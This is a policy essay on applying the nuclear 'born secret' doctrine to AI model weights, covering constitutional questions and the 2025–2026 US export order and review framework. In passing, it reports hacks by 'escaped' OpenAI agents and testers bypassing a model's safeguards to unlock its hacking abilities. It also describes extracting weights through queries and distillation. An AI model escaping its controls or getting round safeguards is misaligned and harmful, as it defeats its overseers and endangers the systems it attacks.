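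SILEX shows why a government might want power over private research, because it concerned the production of bomb material and an executive order would not have covered it. But the Secretary still had to make a specific decision in writing, much as an official does in the ordinary system. A narrower law letting the Secretary classify private enrichment research would have had the same effect from the day of that decision, so default secrecy added protection only before then.

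## Whether AI model weights fit the born-secret rule

The SILEX decision brought one company's laser research under a law that Congress had written with bomb laboratories in mind. People who want similar secrecy for AI may mean any of three things:

- applying the Atomic Energy Act, as it stands, to a model that can reveal nuclear secrets
- passing a new law that makes the weights of powerful models secret from creation
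- classifying AI research, meaning the methods for building and training models

Congress would not need to pass a new law to use the Atomic Energy Act, but the Act covers only nuclear information. A new law on model weights could also address biological weapons and hacking. A new law on research would restrict what scientists write and say, so it would be the hardest of the three to defend as constitutional.

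### Nuclear secrets inside a model

Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI models. They say that a chatbot that gives a user instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact came from public sources, as in the *Progressive* case. They argue that the weights themselves may also be born secret if training has embedded nuclear secrets in them and the public could extract those secrets.

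How the developer releases the model therefore matters. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines can filter the answers, so perhaps only an answer that got past the filter would be secret. Once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer control what the model answers.

The Act's wording gives this argument some support. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to anyone who has a "document, writing, sketch, photograph, plan, model, instrument, appliance, note, or information" that incorporates Restricted Data. Congress surely meant physical models when it wrote "model" in 1954, but a file of weights is "information" on any ordinary reading.

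It is harder to say when weights "incorporate" a secret. A model that has memorised a passage from a leaked report and repeats it on request fits the Act fairly well. Another model might contain no such passage but be good enough at physics to work out a design when asked. That model resembles the young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment, whose design was secret once they produced it, although nobody would have called the physicists themselves Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson recognise that systems able to do their own research make it unclear when a born secret comes into existence. They also suggest that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information might be secret, but a developer could not easily black out part of a model the way a reviewer blacks out a paragraph.

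The Energy Department's own regulation is another obstacle to treating weights as born secret. Under it, a private company's weights would probably stay unclassified in practice until the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary signed a decision to classify them, as happened with SILEX.

The legal question is simpler if the government supplies the secrets. In March 2026, Developments Today's *A Classified Training Environment for AI Models* described a plan to train commercial models on classified data, which would embed that data in the weights. Existing rules on derivative classification could cover such a model without a new legal theory.

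Criminal liability also depends on state of mind. Someone who publishes weights without meaning harm is guilty only if they have "reason to believe" that the data will hurt the United States or help another country. Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could show this. In their reading, Judge Warren assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" once he found the article dangerous. AI companies have also publicly warned about their own products. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to serious risks from hacking and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

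The Act requires a reason to expect harm from particular nuclear data, and a general warning of this kind falls some way short of that. Warren was also deciding on an injunction, not a conviction. A prosecutor could answer that people in every country can download published weights, so some foreign nation is bound to gain. That argument might persuade a judge to stop a release, but it would be harder to convince a jury with it. Using the warnings as evidence would also discourage companies from testing for dangers or disclosing what they find.

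The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* sets a lower test for contractors of any federal agency, who can be liable even if they did not expect the disclosure to cause harm. An AI company that sells chatbots to the Defense Department might therefore face liability that a company without federal customers would not. In 1980, this offence carried only a small fine.

Enforcement would bring back the problem of confirmation, because a company that asks officials whether its model has produced a real secret learns something from the answer. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for testing models, because informal conversations work only for a few large developers. This is sensible, but very specific thresholds would give secrets away.

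The Atomic Energy Act might also block state laws without putting much in their place. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for mass deaths from nuclear and other weapons built with their models' help, but it never became law. Zhang and Henderson think the Act may already give the federal government exclusive control over the nuclear part of such bills. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to intervene at a later stage.

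### Whether weights are speech

A new law making weights secret would stop companies from publishing them. If publishing weights is speech, the law would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to meet the same heavy burden as in the Pentagon Papers case. If it isn't speech, Congress would have much more freedom to restrict it.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. Engineers write training code in programming languages, teach it in graduate courses and discuss it with one another. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and their purpose is to tell a machine what to compute. (Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, so this conclusion suits them.)

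The best-known case on code concerns Daniel Bernstein, who invented an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish a paper about it, along with two computer programs. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence even for the paper. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one.

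Bernstein's programs were source code, the text that programmers write and read. Another program has to translate it into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it. The majority thought cryptographers used source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. The majority replied that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could not remove the protection given to speech, but added that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine and thought exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

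The court in *Bernstein* left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, which would be the closest comparison to weights, as Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Mark and Scher incorrectly write that the court declined to protect it. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, although other courts have borrowed its reasoning. In 2001, one of them applied the First Amendment to a program for unlocking DVDs but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

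Rozenshtein, a law professor, agrees that weights generally fall outside the First Amendment, because even an expert cannot understand them by reading the numbers. He borrows an example from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct.

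This is mostly convincing, but the reasoning in *Bernstein* leaves room for a counterargument. The judges noted that source code let other cryptographers build a working version of a method and test it. AI researchers similarly share weights because outsiders may need them to check a claim about how a model works. A court could accept this argument for a small research model but not for a commercial one.

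The stronger objection concerns what models write. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information from any source. He would also protect a company's choices about training data and guardrails. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) wants courts to apply their most demanding test to laws aimed at language models. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the most important legal questions in AI are now all about the First Amendment.

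Rozenshtein accepts that users may have rights of their own. The government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. But he points out that most people use AI models over the internet and don't need a copy of the weights. This argument supports a ban on publishing weights, but it is weaker support for making them a state secret, because a law that also stopped the public from sending questions to a secret model would cut off its outputs too.

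If weights did count as speech, a copy of the nuclear rule would be hard to defend in court. Courts allow the government to license speech only if it decides quickly, bears the burden of proof, and allows prompt review by a judge. The encryption rules failed this test even though they set a 90-day limit, because officials could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. The nuclear regulation sets no deadline for answering an outsider's proposal to release information. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could be upheld if it had clear standards and proper safeguards.

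### Research secrecy and the need for Congress

Mark and Scher also discuss classifying AI research. They compare computer chips to the material in a bomb and better algorithms to the science behind it. Classification is attractive because one published method could help many developers build stronger models, including developers the government cannot reach.

But a research paper is plainly speech, whatever courts decide about weights. Mark and Scher expect enforcement to count as a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In the *Progressive* case, everyone already knew what a nuclear bomb could do, while Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power. There has been more evidence of harm since then. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) refers to hacks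 by escaped OpenAI agents. Even so, the government would have to connect a particular paper to a particular danger. A paper on training models more cheaply is several steps away from any attack, and other people would have to take each step.

Either kind of secrecy would need an act of Congress. The ordinary classification order does not cover most of what private AI companies produce. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have little doubt that this rule applies. A 2024 decision also ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of the law.

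Mark and Scher reject the most obvious substitute, the Defense Production Act, as a poor basis for keeping software from the public. The Act lets the President direct supplies towards national defence, but weights are not scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them. The government's export-control directives of 2026 restricted some models without a new law, but they rely on powers over exports and do not make anything born secret.

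A new agency would also be slow. By Mark and Scher's figures, a major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, up to 60 in public comment and another 90 in a final review. That is about eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. That would help the agency keep up with new models, but public comment is one of the few ways outsiders could object to an overly broad category.

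### Weights and nuclear information compared

Even if a secrecy law were constitutional, it would make sense only if weights resembled nuclear secrets in the ways that justify secrecy. The table compares weights with weapon designs and with enriched uranium, which governments control as a material.

| | Weapon designs | Enriched uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival produce the same thing? | Yes, with good physicists | Yes, with a costly plant | Not the same numbers, but a model with similar abilities |
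| Are copies easy to make? | Yes | No, each kilogram takes work | Yes |
| Can people use it without expertise? | No | No | Often, with enough computing power |
| Does it have civilian uses? | Hardly any | Yes, in power reactors | Yes, most of its uses |
| Does it lose importance with age? | Slowly | Hardly at all | Quickly in commerce, less so in danger |
| Is the danger known at creation? | Mostly, from the subject | Yes, from quantity and enrichment | Only partly, until someone tests it |

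The best argument for secrecy is that model weights are easy to copy and use. The weights of a large model may fill terabytes, but copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb from a stolen design, whereas a thief with enough computers could run stolen weights almost at once. *Classified frontier* (2026) attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons to their materials and engineering, but with stolen weights, most of the difficult work has already been done. The thief may still face physical obstacles, since making a biological weapon, for example, requires a laboratory as well as advice.

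Keeping a model's weights secret can become much less valuable when another company releases a similar model. The law firm Paul Weiss wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos models, though powerful, were unlikely to remain unique. Competitors do not need Anthropic's weights to train a similar model.

A model that led the market last year may now be ordinary, so its owner loses less if a competitor obtains its weights. But its ability to give dangerous advice does not fade unless somebody improves the defences. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers once companies fix those flaws. Nobody can fix the human body in the same way, so advice on making a disease might stay dangerous for much longer.

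The nuclear comparison is weakest on civilian value. The weights of a general-purpose model are more like reactor technology than a weapon design, and critics in the 1950s thought born secrecy should not apply to reactor technology. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights increase competition and let customers adapt a model without depending on one supplier. Companies that sell AI services have an interest in making this argument, but the benefits are real, and a secrecy law would block them for every harmless model it covered.

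Restricting a narrower category of models would do less harm. NTIA's 2024 *Policy Approaches* discussed limits on particular models trained on biological data. The agency, part of the Commerce Department, thought these limits might make biological weapons harder to design, though they would also reduce transparency. A biological design model at least has a recognisable subject, as a bomb design does, but a law covering general-purpose models would need some other way to identify the dangerous ones because such models have no single subject.

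Lawmakers could decide which weights are born secret by the computing power used in training, a threshold they can set before training begins. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, since a small model trained on the right data might be dangerous while a large one is harmless. Testing is more direct, but it can't start until there is a model to test, and users may later find abilities that the testers missed. The born-secret rule worked tolerably for bombs partly because people could usually tell from the subject of a calculation that it might be dangerous.

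Weights therefore only partly resemble a design or a material. Like enriched uranium, they are produced by an expensive industrial process. But inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and the owner may never find out. Licences, guards and limits on access would work much as they do for nuclear material, but an inventory would not show how many copies exist.

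### Guarding weights without making them secret

The government could require companies to guard their weights without classifying them. Such a security law would apply to the companies that hold the weights and set rules for how they store the files and who may access them. A secrecy law would cover everyone, including a person who found a copy online, and would stop the owner from releasing its own weights.

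AI Frontiers describes five levels of security for model weights set out by the research organisation RAND. The lowest would stop amateur hackers, and the highest is meant to stop the most capable spy agencies, some with more than a thousand staff. At the highest level, a developer might need sealed buildings, computers with no outside connection and checks on where the hardware came from. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said that these measures need not cover a whole company, because most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights. RAND (2026) extended the framework to algorithms. The extended framework offers a way to protect valuable research from theft without forbidding its owner to publish it.

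Security rules would not stop a company from deliberately publishing dangerous weights. To prevent that, the government would need to require a licence or a test before release, but it would not need to make the weights a state secret. It could also treat different parts of a model differently. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) examine how open each component is and the trade-offs that follow. A developer might, for example, publish its test results and keep its weights closed.

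Neither guards nor secrecy can fully protect a model the public is using. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract sensitive information, including the weights. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model by sending it questions. An attacker can also use distillation, training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. Making the original weights secret would not prevent this as long as customers could still ask the model questions.

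### A hypothetical training run

Suppose Congress makes every training run above a certain amount of computing power secret from its start until an official releases the weights. A hypothetical company, Larkspur, begins a 90-day run.

Under a born-secret rule, model weights are secret from the start of training, when they are still random numbers and useless to anyone. The rule applies this early because nobody can predict when the model will become dangerous. Lawmakers have some reason to worry about unfinished or unreleased models. The America First Policy Institute warned in 2026 of an "undisclosed-models loophole" and proposed that companies disclose powerful systems at any stage of development. But disclosing a model to the government is much less burdensome than keeping it secret from everyone else.

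Larkspur saves a copy of the weights every hour in case the computers fail, and by the end of training it has made 2,160 of these checkpoints. The early ones are worthless, but the last few are almost as capable as the finished model. If the law treats each checkpoint as a separate secret, officials must make 2,160 decisions about one training run. A sensible law would let officials release the whole series together and let Larkspur delete the copies it does not need.

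Forty employees need direct access to the weights. Background checks can take months or years, so the run may finish before some employees receive a clearance. Others may never get one, since by some counts nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Larkspur could restrict the work to people who already have clearances, but few of them are likely to be experts in training large models. The Manhattan Project had less of this problem, since most of the leading experts already worked for it.

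Larkspur adapts its trained model for hospitals, law firms and banks by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on specialised data. Each version takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original, so a threshold based on computing power alone would miss it. The law therefore has to cover every version derived from a secret model. It must also specify how to treat cases where Larkspur stores only the changes to the weights in a small separate file, which does nothing without the original.

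The born-secret rule is even harder to apply to distilled copies. A rival can buy ordinary access to a model and train a smaller one on its answers without copying any weights. A law that covers only copied weights would leave the rival's model unclassified. But if the law covers any model trained on a secret model's answers, a student who trains a model on text from the internet might create a state secret without knowing it, because the text could include those answers. Editors in the 1950s faced the same lack of warning about nuclear secrets. A foreign rival could ignore either version of the law. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that in July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

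Larkspur also wants outside researchers to look for dangers. They need clearances, a secure room and an official's agreement that they have a need to know. If they find a serious flaw, they can tell Larkspur and the government but cannot publish it, so other researchers can't check the finding or look for the same flaw elsewhere. Larkspur's own staff might also lose access. Fortune describes reports of a real, much shorter arrangement, under which companies would hold models in secure settings and limit employees' access during a 30-day review.

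Finally, officials approve the finished model for public use over the internet but keep the weights secret. Six months later, a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Under a rule copied from the nuclear one, this does not automatically release Larkspur's weights. Until officials act, American customers can download the foreign model but not the American one. Officials could avoid this by releasing a whole class of models at once, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with areas of research, but only if they could measure capabilities well enough to define the class.

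### The case for default secrecy

The best argument for making weights secret from creation is that nobody can undo the release of dangerous ones. Once a company or a thief publishes them, copies may survive on thousands of computers. Zhang and Henderson make this point about models that contain nuclear information, and it applies equally to other dangers. Paul Weiss also noted that restrictions imposed after a release will not always work, particularly for open models. If officials must identify a danger before they can restrict weights, they may act only after the weights have been released.

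Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disputes part of this. Most people get open models from a few hosting sites or run them on large cloud services, and American law can reach both, so a ban would keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary users even after its release. It would do much less against the users whom advocates of secrecy fear most, such as a foreign government or a criminal group with its own computers.

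Uncertainty about what a new model can do is also a good reason for caution, but it justifies only a delay in publication. A law could require a company to guard its weights, submit the model for testing and wait for a decision before publishing. This would prevent a hasty release as effectively as born secrecy, without turning every checkpoint into a state secret. Born secrecy would add penalties for outsiders who pass on stolen weights, which might deter some of them, but Congress could create that offence separately.

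How long the secrecy should last depends on competitors, which the inequality in the first section left out. Let *h* be the yearly harm from publishing a dangerous set of weights, and *T* the number of years until someone else publishes weights that are just as capable. Secrecy then prevents harm of roughly *hT*, because after that the danger exists anyway. If keeping a harmless set secret costs *k* a year and officials take *t* years to release it, default secrecy is worthwhile when

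*phT* > (1 − *p*)*kt*.

If officials release the weights as soon as a competitor publishes an equivalent, *t* equals *T* and the length of the lead makes no difference. But if the lead lasts six months and secrecy lasts two and a half years, *h* must be five times as large to justify the same rule.

This understates the benefit if people use the delay to prepare. According to *Classified frontier*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and browsers. If companies fix such flaws before a similar model becomes public, attackers will have fewer left to exploit. Even a few months could matter a great deal, but the delay stops helping in this way once the flaws are fixed. A law could keep *t* close to *T* by setting an expiry date or by releasing weights automatically once a comparable model is public, though the Atomic Energy Act contains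 neither provision.

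## Government restrictions on AI models in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule on model weights that included an automatic release. The rule is the closest the United States has come to restricting weights by default, but the next administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

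### The 2025 export rule

The rule mostly limited exports of advanced computer chips. It also put new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights.

The control required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless an exception applied. This requirement held even if no official had examined the model or described any damage it might do. In this respect the rule resembled the Atomic Energy Act, although it was based on computing power rather than subject matter.

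The exceptions covered many transfers to companies based in the United States and allied countries. The rule did not cover published weights, or closed weights less powerful than the best published ones. Whenever somebody published a stronger model, the rule would have stopped covering the closed models it surpassed, without an official decision.

Because the export rule exempted published weights, an American company could end the control on its own weights by publishing them, whereas a company that tried this with Restricted Data could face an injunction. The export rule therefore helped keep weights in the country when their owners already wanted them closed, but it did not stop an owner from releasing a dangerous model to everyone.

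Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025. On May 13, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* records. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule shows that officials can draft a default restriction on weights that ends automatically. But it left no record of licences, delays or prevented thefts, so nobody can say how well it would have worked.

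### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a limited group because of its hacking abilities. Three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model. Officials feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use Fable 5 for hacking.

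Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order restricted who could use two named models, both of them finished and one already on sale. It did not make anything secret from creation, and Anthropic had never published the weights.

The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on June 16. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter's restrictions applied to foreign nationals from every country, including close allies, even though the rule it cited was about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.

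Before the letter was published, Just Security explained that such letters can also rest on a power over activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but this one relied on other provisions. President Trump had compared AI with the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. His comparison was about the urgency and ambition of the two efforts and is not an argument for treating models as nuclear secrets.

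### Anthropic's foreign staff and its customers

US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own employees unless they were citizens or lawful residents, so an engineer who had helped build Fable 5 could suddenly lose access to it.

The nuclear rule excludes everyone without a clearance and a need to know, including nearly all Americans, while the June order formally let any American use the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company nevertheless cut off every customer because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

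Many companies build Anthropic's models into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for tools that might still be sending requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 automatically. These companies also had to consider which of their employees were foreign nationals, in case access returned for Americans only.

The deemed-export theory is strongest for staff who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology. It is weaker for customers, who get answers to their questions without seeing the weights or code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology, and notes that the bureau has long regarded cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a rival can distil a model by asking it enough questions, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though people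 can, with difficulty, reverse-engineer it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and thought its legal authority plausible, though he found the facts unclear.

### Whether the models were unusually dangerous

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Administration officials said experts at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and five other companies testing the release had reportedly unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

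Those abilities seem to have been considerable. The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who runs the National Security Agency (NSA). An unnamed official later confirmed part of the account to the Associated Press (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*), but the NSA declined to comment. Warner's version may be too strong, because finding a flaw in a system is not the same as breaking into it.

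On the evening of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company doubted that any developer could make safeguards perfect. It argued that if one narrow failure were enough to recall a model, no company could launch a new one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent process.

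The two sides also disagreed about their first phone calls. A source familiar with the calls said Anthropic dismissed the concerns. A source close to the company said officials gave no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

More than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They also thought that taking good tools away from defenders was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing. Many of the signatories use AI models for security work, so they have an interest in keeping access but also know something about what rival models can do.

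The disagreement is over which capabilities the bypass unlocked. If it unlocked only what other public models already offered, *T* in the previous section's inequality was zero and the order prevented nothing. If it unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, the order may have given defenders some more time. Outsiders had little evidence for judging which was true, because the letter gave no details of the concern and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

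The government did not need a judge's approval to stop the use of Fable 5, whereas in the *Progressive* case it at least had to present sworn evidence to a judge before getting its injunction.

### How the government lifted the order

The government first let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

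*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's priorities, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. It is unclear whether these promises were conditions for lifting the order. Three days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had to do.

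The reversal took eighteen days, while officials took about four years to declassify Keith Brueckner's patent application on fusion pellets. But Fable 5 already had a huge number of users, Anthropic was worth almost a trillion dollars, and the public knew what the government had taken away. A model that was secret from creation would have no users to complain about losing it, so the quick reversal is poor evidence that officials would release secret weights promptly.

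On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order, arguing among other things that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which sanctions law protects. The government lifted the order a week later. If that leaves the court with nothing to decide, the deemed-export theory will stay untested, as the born-secret doctrine did after the government dropped the *Progressive* case.

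### From the order to a review system

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and computer security. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to create two things within 60 days:

- a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model"
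- a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order also rules out using these provisions to require a licence for releasing models.

The government began reviewing models before the framework was ready. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. The general launch followed on July 9. Google also let the government see one of its models before release that month.

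The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The center is a frequent critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". OpenAI changed its launch plans for GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the order against Anthropic, which supports this view to some extent, though one case can't show what would happen to a company that refused.

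### What is known about the framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and decided not to publish it. On August 4 officials showed it to invited companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Reports conflict about whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen it earlier. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that they had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had yet to see details. Both reports could be true if the draft was an early one.

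Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, companies store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

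The framework does not cover open models, and it includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after their release. But *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies the framework might later include open models.

The benchmarks and the threshold are classified, for sensible reasons. If they were published, attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. The tests are also the government's own information, so the ordinary classification system covers them without any born-secret rule. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of the framework's secrecy, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark.

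The framework is not classified, according to Constantin. Officials therefore did not have to identify any damage its release could cause or set a date for its secrecy to end, both of which classification would require. Defenders of the decision told Mitchell that publication raised national security concerns and that the document was still changing. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons.

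The national security argument could justify removing passages that reveal the tests. It is much less convincing for the rest, such as how a company applies, who chooses the trusted partners and what happens when a company and the government disagree. Officials could also publish a document that is still changing by numbering each version. Senator Moynihan thought secrecy worked like a hidden form of regulation, and in this case the document officials withheld was itself close to a regulation.

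### Requests for publication

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The nonprofit Protect Democracy made its own requests on August 7 and sued in early September, after the agencies produced nothing. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asked the court to order faster handling because the value of the records was "measured in weeks".

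On September 9 more than two dozen organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to the President about the White House AI framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the framework but wanted its standards, structure and operating details made public. They argued that Congress needed the text to write its own AI laws, and that sharing it only with the largest companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

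A small developer can't look up the threshold, so it can't tell whether its model is covered. The magazine editor Jerome Luntz made a similar complaint in 1954, that people without a clearance could not find out what was secret. The problem is less serious here, because a developer that guesses wrong has not broken the law. Developers may also ask the government whether a model is covered, though this is easier for a company that was invited to the briefing.

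The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including who had access to the text and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The restrictions beside the nuclear rule

| | Trigger | Who is bound | Exit | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Creation of nuclear information | Everyone | An official decision, with no deadline | Courts, if the government sues or prosecutes |
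| 2025 export rule | Computing power used in training | Exporters of closed weights | A licence, publication of the weights, or a stronger published model | Public comments on a published text |
| June 2026 order | A letter naming two models | Anthropic | A licence, or withdrawal of the order | None beforehand, then a lawsuit |
| August 2026 framework | A developer's decision to take part, and a finding that its model is covered | Developers that take part | The end of a review of up to 30 days | Lawsuit seeking the text |

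Only the export rule applied automatically to a whole category, as the nuclear rule does. The June order was closer to the Energy Secretary's decision on SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium, because an official had to single out a particular private technology. Under the framework, a company can lawfully release its model without asking permission, at least formally.

The export rule and the framework exempted published weights, and the June order concerned two closed models. None of these three AI restrictions tested whether the government could stop an American developer from publishing weights, or what would happen if it tried. A classify-by-default regime would add that power, so the experience of 2025 and 2026 provides little evidence about whether it would work.

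### What nobody has measured

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, GPT-5.6 reached the general public 13 days after its limited launch, and the framework allows reviews of up to 30 days. These durations are the only firm numbers, and nobody has published an estimate of the losses these delays caused. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using Fable 5, but its older models and its competitors' models kept working, so most of those people probably lost little. The loss was greater for anyone who needed the best available model, such as a security team looking for flaws before attackers found them.

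Some of the predicted harms would take longer to appear. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Their departure would be a serious loss, but Marcus was guessing within hours of the announcement, and the order lasted only 18 days, so it may have changed few people's plans.

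The benefits are just as uncertain. No official has publicly identified an attack that the order prevented, although a prevented attack would be hard to detect and officials might want to keep it secret. The reviews could be easier to judge, because the government could publish how many models it has examined, how long each review took and how many serious flaws developers fixed as a result, without revealing the tests or the threshold.
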